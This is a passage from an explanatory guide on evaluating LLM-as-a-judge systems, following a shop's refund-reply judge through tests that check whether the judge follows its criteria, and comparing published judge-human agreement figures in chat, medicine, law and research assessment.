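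Mukherjee and colleagues added human-rated examples to the prompt of sarvam-m, an open model they had already trained on human ratings, and its correlation with human raters reached 0.184. When they instead stretched and shifted a trained judge's scores to fit the same kind of human ratings, without examples in the prompt, the correlation never got that high. The examples had evidently changed more than the judge's use of the scale. But 0.184 is still far too low for the judge to replace a human rater, and the result comes from one model on one set of health questions.

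These findings don't support a rule about when to use examples. The same change helped one model and hurt another, often by so little that a second run might have reversed the result, and several studies changed the instructions along with the examples. The shop should first improve the criterion, then add a few examples for the boundaries that are still unclear, and compare the prompts with and without examples on its development set.

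For that comparison, the staff need to know how much the judge's verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same. Suppose they run the prompt without examples twice on 200 replies, and six verdicts change. If they then add the examples and eight verdicts differ from the first run, most of those eight could have changed anyway. If 30 differ instead, the examples are affecting the verdicts, and the staff can read those 30 replies to see how many the judge now gets right, how many it now gets wrong, and whether it catches more of the incorrect deadlines.

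## Checking that the judge applies the criteria it was given

Suppose the shop's judge agrees with the refund staff on 95% of replies. It may be comparing each reply with the policy in the prompt, but a judge that relied on its prior instead could agree with them nearly as often, because 30 days is a common return window. The staff might only notice that the judge was ignoring the policy when the shop changed its deadline.

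Many published tests of judges use criteria that describe qualities models already learn to prefer in training, such as clear writing and harmless advice. High agreement in these tests shows that the judge and the raters have similar standards, but the judge's could come from either the prompt or its training. To tell the two apart, researchers remove or change the criteria and count how many verdicts change.

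### Removing the criteria

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared four levels of instruction on eight collections of human-rated texts, covering 34 qualities from the fluency of news summaries to the element of surprise in short stories. The lowest level used no prompt. The generic prompt asked only for a rating of the response's quality from 1 to 5. Another prompt added the name of the criterion, such as "Logicality", and the full rubric also defined the criterion and described what earned each score. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with human ratings.

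| Judge | No prompt | Generic prompt | Criterion's name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but the definition and score descriptions added only 0.001 to its correlation. The full rubric was more useful to the two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, and it also helped with unusual criteria. On one collection of stories, the average correlation across models rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the full rubric. On reasoning problems, where raters looked for specific faults such as a missing step, it rose from 0.294 to 0.392.

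The "no prompt" column uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i* after seeing the task and the preceding tokens. If a text had two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity would be 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity depends only on what the model learned in training, so it serves as a baseline for a judge without criteria. For qualities of the writing itself, such as fluency, it correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for the scores that the models gave when prompted.

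These models date from 2023 and 2024. The result could also mean either that GPT-4 Turbo ignored the rubric or that the rubric described the standard it would have applied anyway. Telling these explanations apart requires criteria that conflict with the judge's default standard.

### Changing the definition of safety

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts for judges that decide whether a request to a chatbot is safe. Organisations define safety differently. For example, a newspaper's writing assistant may have to describe violence that a general chatbot would avoid. The researchers tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models trained specially for safety checks. The largest of their own datasets had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Human annotators labelled each request by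 topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under different definitions of safety.

The standard definition covered five topics, including misinformation, self-harm and sexual content, and generally treated neutral information about them as safe. When Alloula and colleagues removed this definition from the prompt, average accuracy changed by at most about 0.02. A high agreement rate on these requests would therefore not have been evidence that the judges were using the definition.

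They then altered the definition in two ways. Variant A made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Variant B made any mention of the five topics unsafe, even a question about where to find help. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%. Their accuracy under the new definitions was up to 0.15 lower than under the standard one.

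Alloula and colleagues measure a judge's steerability as the share of verdicts that change when the definition changes:

steerability = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*xᵢ*, *s*′) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ*, *s*)]

Here *f*(*xᵢ*, *s*) is the judge's verdict on item *xᵢ* under definition *s*, *s*′ is the altered definition and *N* is the number of items. The bracket is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. The formula counts every change, including wrong ones, so interpreting it also requires the judge's accuracy under the altered definition.

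To test whether the judges were simply bad at following unusual instructions, Alloula and colleagues wrote a definition that made any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe. On 240 exchanges about sports and other subjects, most judges were right more than 95% of the time. Most also followed this rule on the original requests, where it made even harmful ones "safe". The exceptions included Tiny Aya, a small model, and the Claude models, which got 15% to 45% of those requests wrong. Most judges could therefore apply an absurd rule, but had trouble with one that differed from the usual rule on only a few points.

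The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to be part of the problem. Steerability more than doubled when the prompt used the labels "1" and "2" instead and didn't mention safety. The table shows balanced accuracy on the multilingual dataset for judging requests alone and for judging chatbots' replies to them.

| Definition | Requests: safe/unsafe | Requests: 1/2 | Replies: safe/unsafe | Replies: 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
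| Standard | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Variant A | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Variant B | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

The neutral labels restored the accuracy lost on requests under variant A. But they lowered accuracy on replies under variant B to about chance, so the extra changes weren't always correct. The relabelled prompt also stated the rule for each topic more directly, which may account for some of the improvement.

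Steerability varied considerably, with GPT-5.2 among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. A judge that adapted to one variant usually adapted to the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65). Steerability was not reliably related to accuracy under the standard definition, so the shop can't infer how steerable its judge is from the judge's agreement with the staff.

### Stricter, looser and reworded policies

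Judges responded much more strongly to changes in how strict the criteria were. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had five models judge records of AI agents' actions under a strict and a lenient version of the same safety policy. The strict version used phrases such as "any violation", and the lenient one phrases such as "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five, it changed 59%. All but one of the changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy.

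The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A more lenient threshold moves all borderline cases in the same direction, whereas variant A in the previous study reversed the usual treatment of particular topics. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, on which verdicts probably change more easily. They checked the direction of the changes but not how many there should have been, so a judge that changed 71% of its verdicts may have changed too many.

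Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same obligations, exceptions and threshold. Because verdicts can vary between runs of the same prompt, they ran the original three times and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed from the share that changed after a rewrite. Rewrites changed 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but 6.8% changed between identical runs, so the rewrites accounted for only about 1 percentage point.

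One rewrite had a clear effect on the other three small models. Moving the exceptions from the rules they modified to a separate section at the start changed 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the ordinary variation. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such effect on average. Weng and colleagues say the models responded about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones, but their figures show a much larger response to the real ones. Still, if the shop used one of the affected models, up to one verdict in eleven could depend on whether the sale-item exception came before or after the general rule.

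### Facts that the judge lacks or disputes

A judge may also need facts it didn't learn in training, such as the meaning of a new slang term. Alloula and colleagues call the share of verdicts that change when such information is added context-sensitivity:

context-sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*xᵢ* + *cᵢ*, *s*) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ*, *s*)]

where *cᵢ* is the added information about item *xᵢ* and the definition *s* stays the same. The information doesn't alter the correct verdict, so low context-sensitivity is only a problem if the judge was wrong without it.

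They measured it on 194 English requests containing slang or references to events after July 2024, which is close to when many judges' training data ends. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for GPT-OSS, but Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanations. Explanations taken from other requests had little effect, so the judges weren't just reacting to extra text. In the multilingual dataset, explaining regional terms brought no consistent gain, probably because most judges already understood them. In both datasets, judges changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words.

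In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a fact in the prompt contradicts one the judge learned in training. They gave 13 judges general-knowledge questions, each with a reference answer, and told them to grade by the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a different answer. A judge following its instructions should accept an answer that matches the new reference, even if that reference contradicts its training.

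GPT-4o often rejected such answers. Its accuracy fell by 8 to 22 percentage points when the new reference was plausible, and by 27 to 49 points when it came from an unrelated question. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. The drop nearly disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose a new reference that matched the answer the judge would have given. The judges could do the task, but tended to rely on what they had learned in training when it conflicted with the reference.

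Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's largest drop from 49 to 34 points. Asking the model to reason step by step increased that drop to 66 points, although reasoning helped when the new reference was plausible.

The shop's deadline is an easier case than most of these questions because it's a private fact that varies from shop to shop. Lee and colleagues found smaller drops for facts that change often, perhaps because training ties a model less firmly to one answer. A current judge will probably apply a 14-day deadline stated in the prompt. An older or cheaper model may not, so the shop should test one before relying on it.

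### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

The wording of a criterion can sometimes be enough to predict the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B apply about 43,000 medical criteria from HealthBench to answers from four models. They trained a small classifier to predict the verdicts from the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88% on criteria it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "not" and "fails" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

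This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If the shop required every reply to give the exact hour of the deadline, nearly all replies would fail, and anyone could predict that from the criterion. So Bagaria and colleagues also tested the judge directly, by having another model write two answers for each criterion, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Qwen passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In 17.8% it did the opposite, and in the rest it gave both the same verdict.

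Next, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% from Llama. Most of the other answers failed both the original criterion and its reversal. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, because a reversed criterion isn't always the exact opposite. For example, an answer that mentions no dose satisfies neither "recommends the right dose" nor "recommends a wrong dose". The judge was also a small model from 2024, and an even older small model wrote the reversed criteria, so these results probably overstate the problem for current judges.

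The numbers on a rating scale can also influence a judge. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) kept the description of each level but reversed the numbers, so that the best answers earned the lowest score. After the scores were converted back, agreement fell or stayed the same in all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. A judge that went only by the descriptions should have given the same ratings as before. Anyone who wants 1 to mean "excellent" would be safer having the judge give better answers higher scores and converting the scores afterwards.

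### Interference between criteria

Putting all the criteria in one prompt can save money, but the verdict on one criterion can then depend on the other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on each criterion alone with verdicts on the full list. With Qwen3-32B as the judge and medical answers from HealthBench, only 36% of answers received the same verdicts on every criterion both ways. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference.

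The two methods agreed on individual criteria 88.7% of the time, so the problem is smaller for each criterion than the 36% suggests. If changes were independent, all nine verdicts would stay the same for only about 34% of answers (0.887⁹). But if the shop requires a reply to pass every criterion, one changed verdict can change the result.

The study also changed the order of the criteria, compared shorter lists with longer ones and added criteria from unrelated conversations. On scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between the scores Qwen3-32B gave when judging criteria separately and together grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. In one example, Qwen3-14B rated an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for factual support when judging that criterion alone. When it also judged comprehension and readability, its factual support rating fell to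 2, while its comprehension rating rose from 3 to 4.

Training can reduce these differences. The study trained judges to reason about each criterion in a list as they would if it appeared alone. For Qwen3-8B, the share of scientific answers with identical scores rose from 22% to 59%. Greater consistency didn't always improve judgement, however. On the medical answers, the trained model agreed slightly less often with GPT-4.1, the reference judge.

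*RubricEval* tested both methods against reference labels and found that judging each criterion separately was more accurate than judging the whole list at once. With reasoning before each verdict, GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% on separate criteria and 70.4% on whole lists. Reasoning added about 7 points with either method. Separate judging also made different judges agree more closely. When GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B judged whole lists without reasoning, the share of criteria they considered met in the same set of answers ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate criteria and reasoning, it ranged from 62% to 74%. Separate judging requires one call per criterion for each answer.

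### Errors on difficult criteria

A judge that checks one criterion per call can still be reliable on most criteria but little better than chance on the difficult ones. *RubricEval* has a hard subset of 1,452 items on which four judges still disagreed after considering each criterion separately. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.41% on the easy items and 55.97% on the hard ones.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on hard items |
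|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.65% |
| GPT-4o | 55.97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.04% |
| o3 | 84.81% |

The differences between models are large, but the labels are imperfect. They come from o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the benchmark includes only hard items on which those two agreed, which gives o3 an advantage. In a human check of 160 items from the whole benchmark, people agreed with the labels 85% of the time. All of these judges now have successors.

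Judges had particular trouble deciding whether an answer stayed in its assigned role or on topic, and these criteria often leave room for interpretation. For the shop, a similarly hard item might be a reply that gives the right deadline but hedges it. A validation set of mostly plain replies would hardly test the judge on such cases.

### When a prior does no harm

If a judge's prior matches the shop's standard, it may not matter whether the verdict comes from the prompt or from training. For some criteria, such as whether a sentence is clear, the prior is the reason to use a language model at all, because the shop doesn't have to write a complete definition. A strong prior can also protect against mistakes in the prompt. If the staff accidentally wrote a criterion that rewarded rude replies, a judge that followed the prompt perfectly would reward them. Alloula and colleagues warn that more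 adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to incorrect or irrelevant information, and they accept human agreement as a sufficient test when the user wants the model's own standard.

The argument only works if the prior continues to match the staff's judgments. The shop may change its policy, or the assistant may start making a new kind of mistake for which the staff's judgments differ from the prior. Measuring agreement on old replies can't predict either problem. The shop could therefore rely on the prior for clarity and tone, but it needs a steerable judge for the deadline and the sale-item rule.

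### A criterion-change test for the shop

The staff can run similar experiments on replies from the development set. They first remove the policy and the criterion from the prompt and ask the judge only whether each reply is correct. If the judge's agreement with the staff barely falls, the original agreement rate is weak evidence that the judge uses the policy. But as with GPT-4 Turbo, this doesn't prove that the judge would ignore a policy that conflicts with its default verdicts.

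The next step is to change the criterion in ways that have a known effect on the correct verdicts. Suppose the staff would pass 160 of 200 replies and fail 40, including 18 that fail only because they don't mention when the 30 days start. The results might look like this:

| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that should change | Of these, changed | Other verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 0 | – | 4 |
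| Same criterion in different words | 0 | – | 6 |
| Starting point no longer required | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| Deadline of 14 days instead of 30 | 163 | 158 | 1 |
| Meanings of "Yes" and "No" swapped | 200 | 193 | – |
| "Yes" only if the reply contains a question mark | 124 | 121 | 2 |

The staff don't have to label the replies again for each row. If they noted the reason for every failure, they already know which 18 replies lack only the starting point. With a 14-day deadline, all 160 correct replies become wrong, and three replies that wrongly promised 14 days become right. A program can find the question marks. Swapping the meanings of "Yes" and "No" gives an exact reversal, so no answer can fail both versions.

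The first two rows measure ordinary variation and the effect of wording. The question-mark rule has the same purpose as the rule about ball sports. A judge that fails to follow it has a general problem with following the prompt, which the staff should fix first. This judge follows it almost perfectly and also applies a new deadline, so its problem is the starting point.

The total number of changes would partly hide this problem. Dropping the requirement changed 11 verdicts, but only 6 of them were among the 18 that should have changed. The other 5 are about as many as a second run would change anyway.

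To find the cause, the staff should look at the 12 replies whose verdicts should have changed but didn't. If the judge passed a reply both times, it was ignoring the original requirement to state a starting point, probably because it treated "30 days" as correct enough. If the judge failed a reply both times, it was still applying that requirement after it was removed from the prompt.

In the first case, the shop could make the starting point a separate criterion, add a graded example of a reply that lacks one, or replace "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels. The staff should write any new wording themselves, because Asgari and colleagues found that a rubric tends to drift towards the standard of the model that revises it. If the judge's own model rewrote the criterion, the judge might follow the new version closely only because the wording had moved towards the judge's prior.

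After each change, the staff can rerun the relevant rows of the test. If the judge still ignores the starting point, they could instead have it copy the number of days and the starting point from each reply, and use a short program to compare them with the policy.

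## Comparing the result with published agreement across tasks

On the shop's 100 labelled replies, the judge agreed with the refund staff 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41. Published studies can help the staff decide whether that is typical, but only if they used a similar task and measured agreement similarly. The same judge can score 66% or 85% on the same benchmark, depending on which cases the researchers leave out.

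### General chat and writing

Both of those percentages come from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, best known for finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 compared each pair of chatbot answers in both orders, and the study counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of the comparisons of first answers. Agreement rose to 85% when the study kept only the comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the expert had picked a winner. By this count, people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

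Part of the increase from 66% agreement with ties to 85% without them is due to chance, because a random guess is right a third of the time when ties are allowed and half the time when they aren't. If all verdicts were equally common, these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.49 and 0.70. Kappa corrects for chance and still rises, so chance can't be the whole explanation. The comparisons that dropped out were probably the close ones, where agreement is hardest. The 66% figure is therefore the better benchmark for a team that allows ties.

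Agreement with human raters on chatbot answers is also a poor guide to agreement on other kinds of text. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. Agreement varied widely across datasets and across the qualities being rated. The models tended to agree more with non-experts than with experts, and more on text written by people than on text written by models. Both patterns suggest lower agreement for a typical user, who wants a judge to grade model-written text as an expert would.

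The variation persists in newer models. In the November 2026 test by Omar and colleagues, judges with a standard prompt did well enough to replace a human rater in only about a third of cases.

### Medicine and mental health

Medicine has enough studies to show roughly how much agreement is usual. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026, in which judges assessed diagnoses, clinical notes, answers to patients and similar texts. GPT-4o was the most common judge. Thirteen studies reported an agreement rate with experts, ranging from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. Ten reported Cohen's kappa, from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. Thirteen reported a correlation, from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69.

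The ranges draw on at most 36 of the 134 studies, and fewer if any study appears in more than one of these groups. Researchers who found poor agreement may also have been less likely to use the judge or publish the result, so the medians could overstate the agreement that a new medical judge would reach.

GPT-5.2, a much newer model than most of the others, had the lowest agreement rate. It agreed with experts 66% of the time when choosing among four labels, including "broad" and "narrow", for how well a medical term matched a database entry. Four older and mostly small models had the highest rate, 96%, when they jointly scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. In another study, a judge checked 13,290 individual statements in summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89% of them. Agreement was 73% for mental-health counselling, where the rubric used more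 subjective language.

Li and colleagues conclude that judges do better on narrow tasks with well-defined rubrics. Within mental health, DeepSeek-R1 reached a correlation of 0.94, the highest in the review, on one part of a rubric for psychological safety, while GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on counselling responses. The field is therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge will do.

Some reported figures depend on how the researchers defined agreement. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first measure is easier to meet when experts disagree more. For example, if two refund staff members labeled a reply differently, any yes/no verdict would match one of them.

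Agreement can also be much lower on harder cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human raters when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but 0.24 when it checked deliberately altered versions. The lower value is far below the review's summary range, which suggests that the range leaves out some results from more difficult conditions. In a study of summaries of patient records, judges' scores for some qualities correlated less with expert ratings than did BERTScore, an older automatic measure that compares a text with a reference and applies no criteria.

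*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, compared GPT-4.1's judgments with physicians' on whether answers met each of 34 criteria. GPT-4.1 reached an F1 score of 0.71, averaged over met and unmet criteria. In five of seven subject areas, it matched the physicians' labels better than the average physician did. Physicians often disagreed with each other about the same answers, so 0.71 is a better score than it may look beside the agreement rates above.

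Agreement was lower when experts chose which of two answers they preferred overall. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with mental-health experts 64%. Guessing would give about 50%.

### Law

Studies of legal tasks cover several kinds of judging, from single yes/no criteria to marks for a whole exam. Among these, *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the judge closest in form to the shop's. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, assessed answers to Chinese legal questions by deciding separately whether an answer met each criterion. Experts had written an average of 19 criteria for each question, such as whether an answer states that a repairer's claim on a car takes priority over an earlier mortgage.

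Three legal experts then applied the same criteria to six models' answers to 50 of the questions, each making roughly 5,700 decisions. On average, the judge agreed with an expert on 79.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. It ranked 90% of model pairs in the same order as the experts did. The human check cost about $221, so a small organisation could afford one of this size.

Agreement among judges was much higher. When Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen with GPT-5, GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6, about 99% of the pairs of models kept the same order. But of the 18 models in that test, some scored below 20% and the best scored 75%. Almost any judge could order many of those pairs correctly, so the 99% is not evidence that the judges would agree on close pairs or that experts would agree with them.

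#### Legal judgments and advice

In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the judgments of Chinese appeal courts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored these judgments from 0 to 5 on four qualities, and four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Its Spearman correlations with the experts were 0.77 for whether the ruling matched the real court's, 0.71 for reasoning, 0.63 for the use of statutes and 0.45 for the facts. On the simpler question of whether the appeal succeeded or failed, kappa was 0.452.

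The scoring rules may partly explain the high correlation for the ruling. They required a score of 0 for any judgment that wrongly upheld or overturned the original decision, which probably produced many zeros on which the judge and experts could easily agree. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, had also prepared the summaries of the real cases, and experts checked only about 5% of these. If it misread a document while writing a summary, it could repeat the mistake when judging.

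A model that judges one kind of legal work well may judge another badly. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three model judges with legal experts on three tasks: analysing a case, drafting a legal document, and asking a client questions to uncover missing facts. GPT-5.1's Pearson correlation with the experts was 0.81 for case analysis but 0.47 for client questions. Qwen3-Max did better on client questions (0.85) than on case analysis (0.61). Gemini 3 Pro did well on both, with 0.81 for case analysis and 0.86 for client questions.

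These differences are less certain than they look. Shi and colleagues sampled at least 10% of the questions in each area, and the client task had only 60 questions, so the correlations for that task may rest on very few cases. They chose Gemini 3 Pro as their judge because it had agreed best with the experts in this test, so a new sample would probably show somewhat lower agreement.

#### Law exams in Germany and Poland

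Human graders of law exams often disagree. In an earlier German study, 23 graders marked the same 15 exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by 6.5 points on average. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) therefore compared their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with three reviewers per solution. The judge and the reviewers graded 45 written solutions to German legal cases from 0 to 100. A third of the solutions came from people working without AI, a third from people using it and a third from AI alone. The reviewers did not know which solutions came from which group.

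The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and kappa for whether a solution passed was 0.60. On average, the judge was as strict as the reviewers, but its score for a single solution was typically 10.8 points away from their average. The gap between the reviewers' own highest and lowest scores for a solution was larger, averaging 23.9 points.

Whether 0.76 is good depends on how well another human reviewer would have done. Nagl and colleagues report a reliability of 0.84 for the reviewers' combined scores. If that refers to an average of three reviewers, two single reviewers would correlate at roughly 0.64. A fourth reviewer would then correlate at about 0.73 with the average of the other three, by the formula for averaged scores given earlier, which is close to the judge's 0.76.

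The correlation for GPT-5.4-mini fell to 0.64 on solutions written by models. It passed the alternative annotator test, the statistical rule for replacing human raters, on human-written solutions by winning against three of the five reviewers, but it won against none on model-written solutions. The other five judges also did worse on model-written solutions. These results are uncertain because there were only 15 model-written solutions, and the pass on human-written solutions is uncertain because there were so few reviewers.

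A Polish exam produced a far worse result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for the chamber that settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment. The official exam committee marked the three judgments, and GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria taken from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

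The committee gave the scripts 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, and GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85. The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three scripts and GPT-4o passed them. The scores for language were fairly close, but those for legal content were not. The committee gave every script 0 out of 30 for the use of legal provisions, and GPT-4o gave every script 28. The committee noted that some drafts looked like real rulings at first glance, although their reasoning was wrong.

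The Pearson correlation between the two sets of marks is 0.80, higher than in the German study, because GPT-4o put the worst script last. But a correlation from three scripts is almost worthless as evidence, and this one doesn't show that GPT-4o's marks were 63 points too high on average. The German result is more reassuring because Nagl and colleagues also reported an average difference close to zero.

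The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap. The Polish judge was an older model, and all the scripts it graded were bad and written by AI models. Karp and colleagues didn't test whether a newer judge would have noticed the errors. The result gives a shop that uses GPT-4o or a similar model a reason to check absolute scores, particularly on fluent replies that contain serious mistakes.

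### Research reports, interviews and other languages

Research quality is harder to define than a legal rule, and experts often disagree about it. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare research reports that AI systems had written after running experiments. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and assigned five to each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the individual choices, while two experts judging the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time.

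These percentages don't show that the judge understands research better than the experts do. The experts disagreed so much that even a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched only 72% to 78% of their choices, depending on how the votes were distributed. GPT-5.5 sided with the majority on eight of the ten pairs, so its 68% was close to that limit. But ten pairs is a very small sample, and the 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54%, which is barely better than guessing, to 80%.

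Raters have even more room to disagree when they judge interpretations of interviews. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave five models excerpts from interviews with maths teachers and asked them to explain in one sentence what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the explanations, and trained raters also scored 60 of them, with three raters for each explanation.

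The judge's scores reflected the broad differences between the five models but were at a different level from the human scores. On individual excerpts, its faithfulness and correctness scores diverged from the human ratings, especially when the meaning was not literal. For example, a teacher who says "Well, that went smoothly" after describing a chaotic lesson means the opposite, so a good explanation has to contradict the literal words.

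Some of the mismatch may come from differences in the criteria. The judge used ready-made definitions from a commercial evaluation service, such as whether a response stays within the material provided. The human raters used their own definitions, one of which was about preserving nuance. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to eliminate weak models and leaving the final assessment to people. Even the finding about broad differences is tentative, because people rated only 12 explanations from each model.

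Language may also affect agreement. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no correlation between model judges and human raters on health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. A plausible cause is that Kannada and Malayalam have much less training data than English, but the choice of models and the subject may also have contributed. The Chinese and German legal results show that model judges can agree reasonably well with experts in languages other than English, although both languages have plenty of training text. A team working in a less common language should collect its own human ratings in that language before relying on agreement figures from another.

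### The figures side by side

The table lists the main results with the conditions under which researchers obtained them.

| Task | Judge | Human raters | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | GPT-4 | Experts | 80 two-turn questions | 85% agreement without ties, 66% with ties |
| Healthcare, many tasks: Li and colleagues | Various, most often GPT-4o | Experts | 10 to 13 studies per measure | Medians: 83% agreement, kappa 0.78, correlation 0.69 |
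| Medical criteria (HealthBench) | GPT-4.1 | Physicians | 34 criteria | F1 0.71 |
| Legal criteria: Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Three legal experts | 50 questions, six answers each | 79.4% agreement, kappa 0.589 |
| Appeal judgments: Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Four legal experts | 50 cases | Kappa 0.452, Spearman 0.45 to 0.77 |
| Three kinds of legal work: Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3 Pro | Three legal experts per answer | At least 10% of questions in each area | Pearson 0.47 to 0.86 |
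| German law exam: Nagl and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Three reviewers per solution | 45 solutions | Pearson 0.76, pass/fail kappa 0.60 |
| Polish law exam: Karp and colleagues | GPT-4o | Official committee | 3 scripts | 63 points out of 100 too high on average |
| Research reports: Artiles and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 50 people with graduate degrees | 10 pairs | 68% agreement |
| Meaning of interview excerpts: Han and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three trained raters per item | 60 explanations | Similar broad trends, different score levels |

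Only a few of these rows are even roughly comparable. The 85% for chatbots and the 68% for research reports both come from choices between two options, but the chatbot figure leaves out ties, while the experts comparing research reports had to pick one even when they saw little difference. Neither figure is comparable with the 79.4% for legal criteria, where the judge decided whether a single answer met a stated requirement.

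The kappas in the two legal studies, 0.589 and 0.60, are almost identical but measure different kinds of agreement. The first is an average of comparisons with one expert at a time, while the second compares the judge with three reviewers' combined score. A combined score is easier to match, so the judge in the first study had the harder test.

Correlations are comparable only with other correlations, and even then Pearson and Spearman can give different values for the same scores. The healthcare medians mix studies with different numbers of labels, raters and judges. They are useful for spotting a result far outside the usual range, but not as a pass mark.

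### What might explain the differences

Better criteria are the explanation with the strongest experimental support, at least within a single task. In *RubricBench*, for example, human-written rubrics made GPT-5.1 far more accurate. It is much less certain that criteria explain why agreement differs between fields, because comparisons such as the one between hospital summaries and counselling also involve different judges, texts and experts.

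The legal studies give mixed support to the idea that model judges do best when there is something definite to check. In the German exam, the same model judge and reviewers graded ten aspects of each solution. They agreed most on aspects with structured criteria, such as the correct result, and least on presentation and form. In the Chinese appeal cases, though, the model judge agreed with experts least about facts and considerably more about the quality of reasoning. The original judgments averaged about 5,000 Chinese characters, and finding a missing fact in so much text may be harder than assessing an argument. That explanation is a guess, since Yang and colleagues did not vary the length.

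Disagreement among human raters puts a mathematical limit on agreement. The clearest case is the research reports, where the limit is 72% to 78%.

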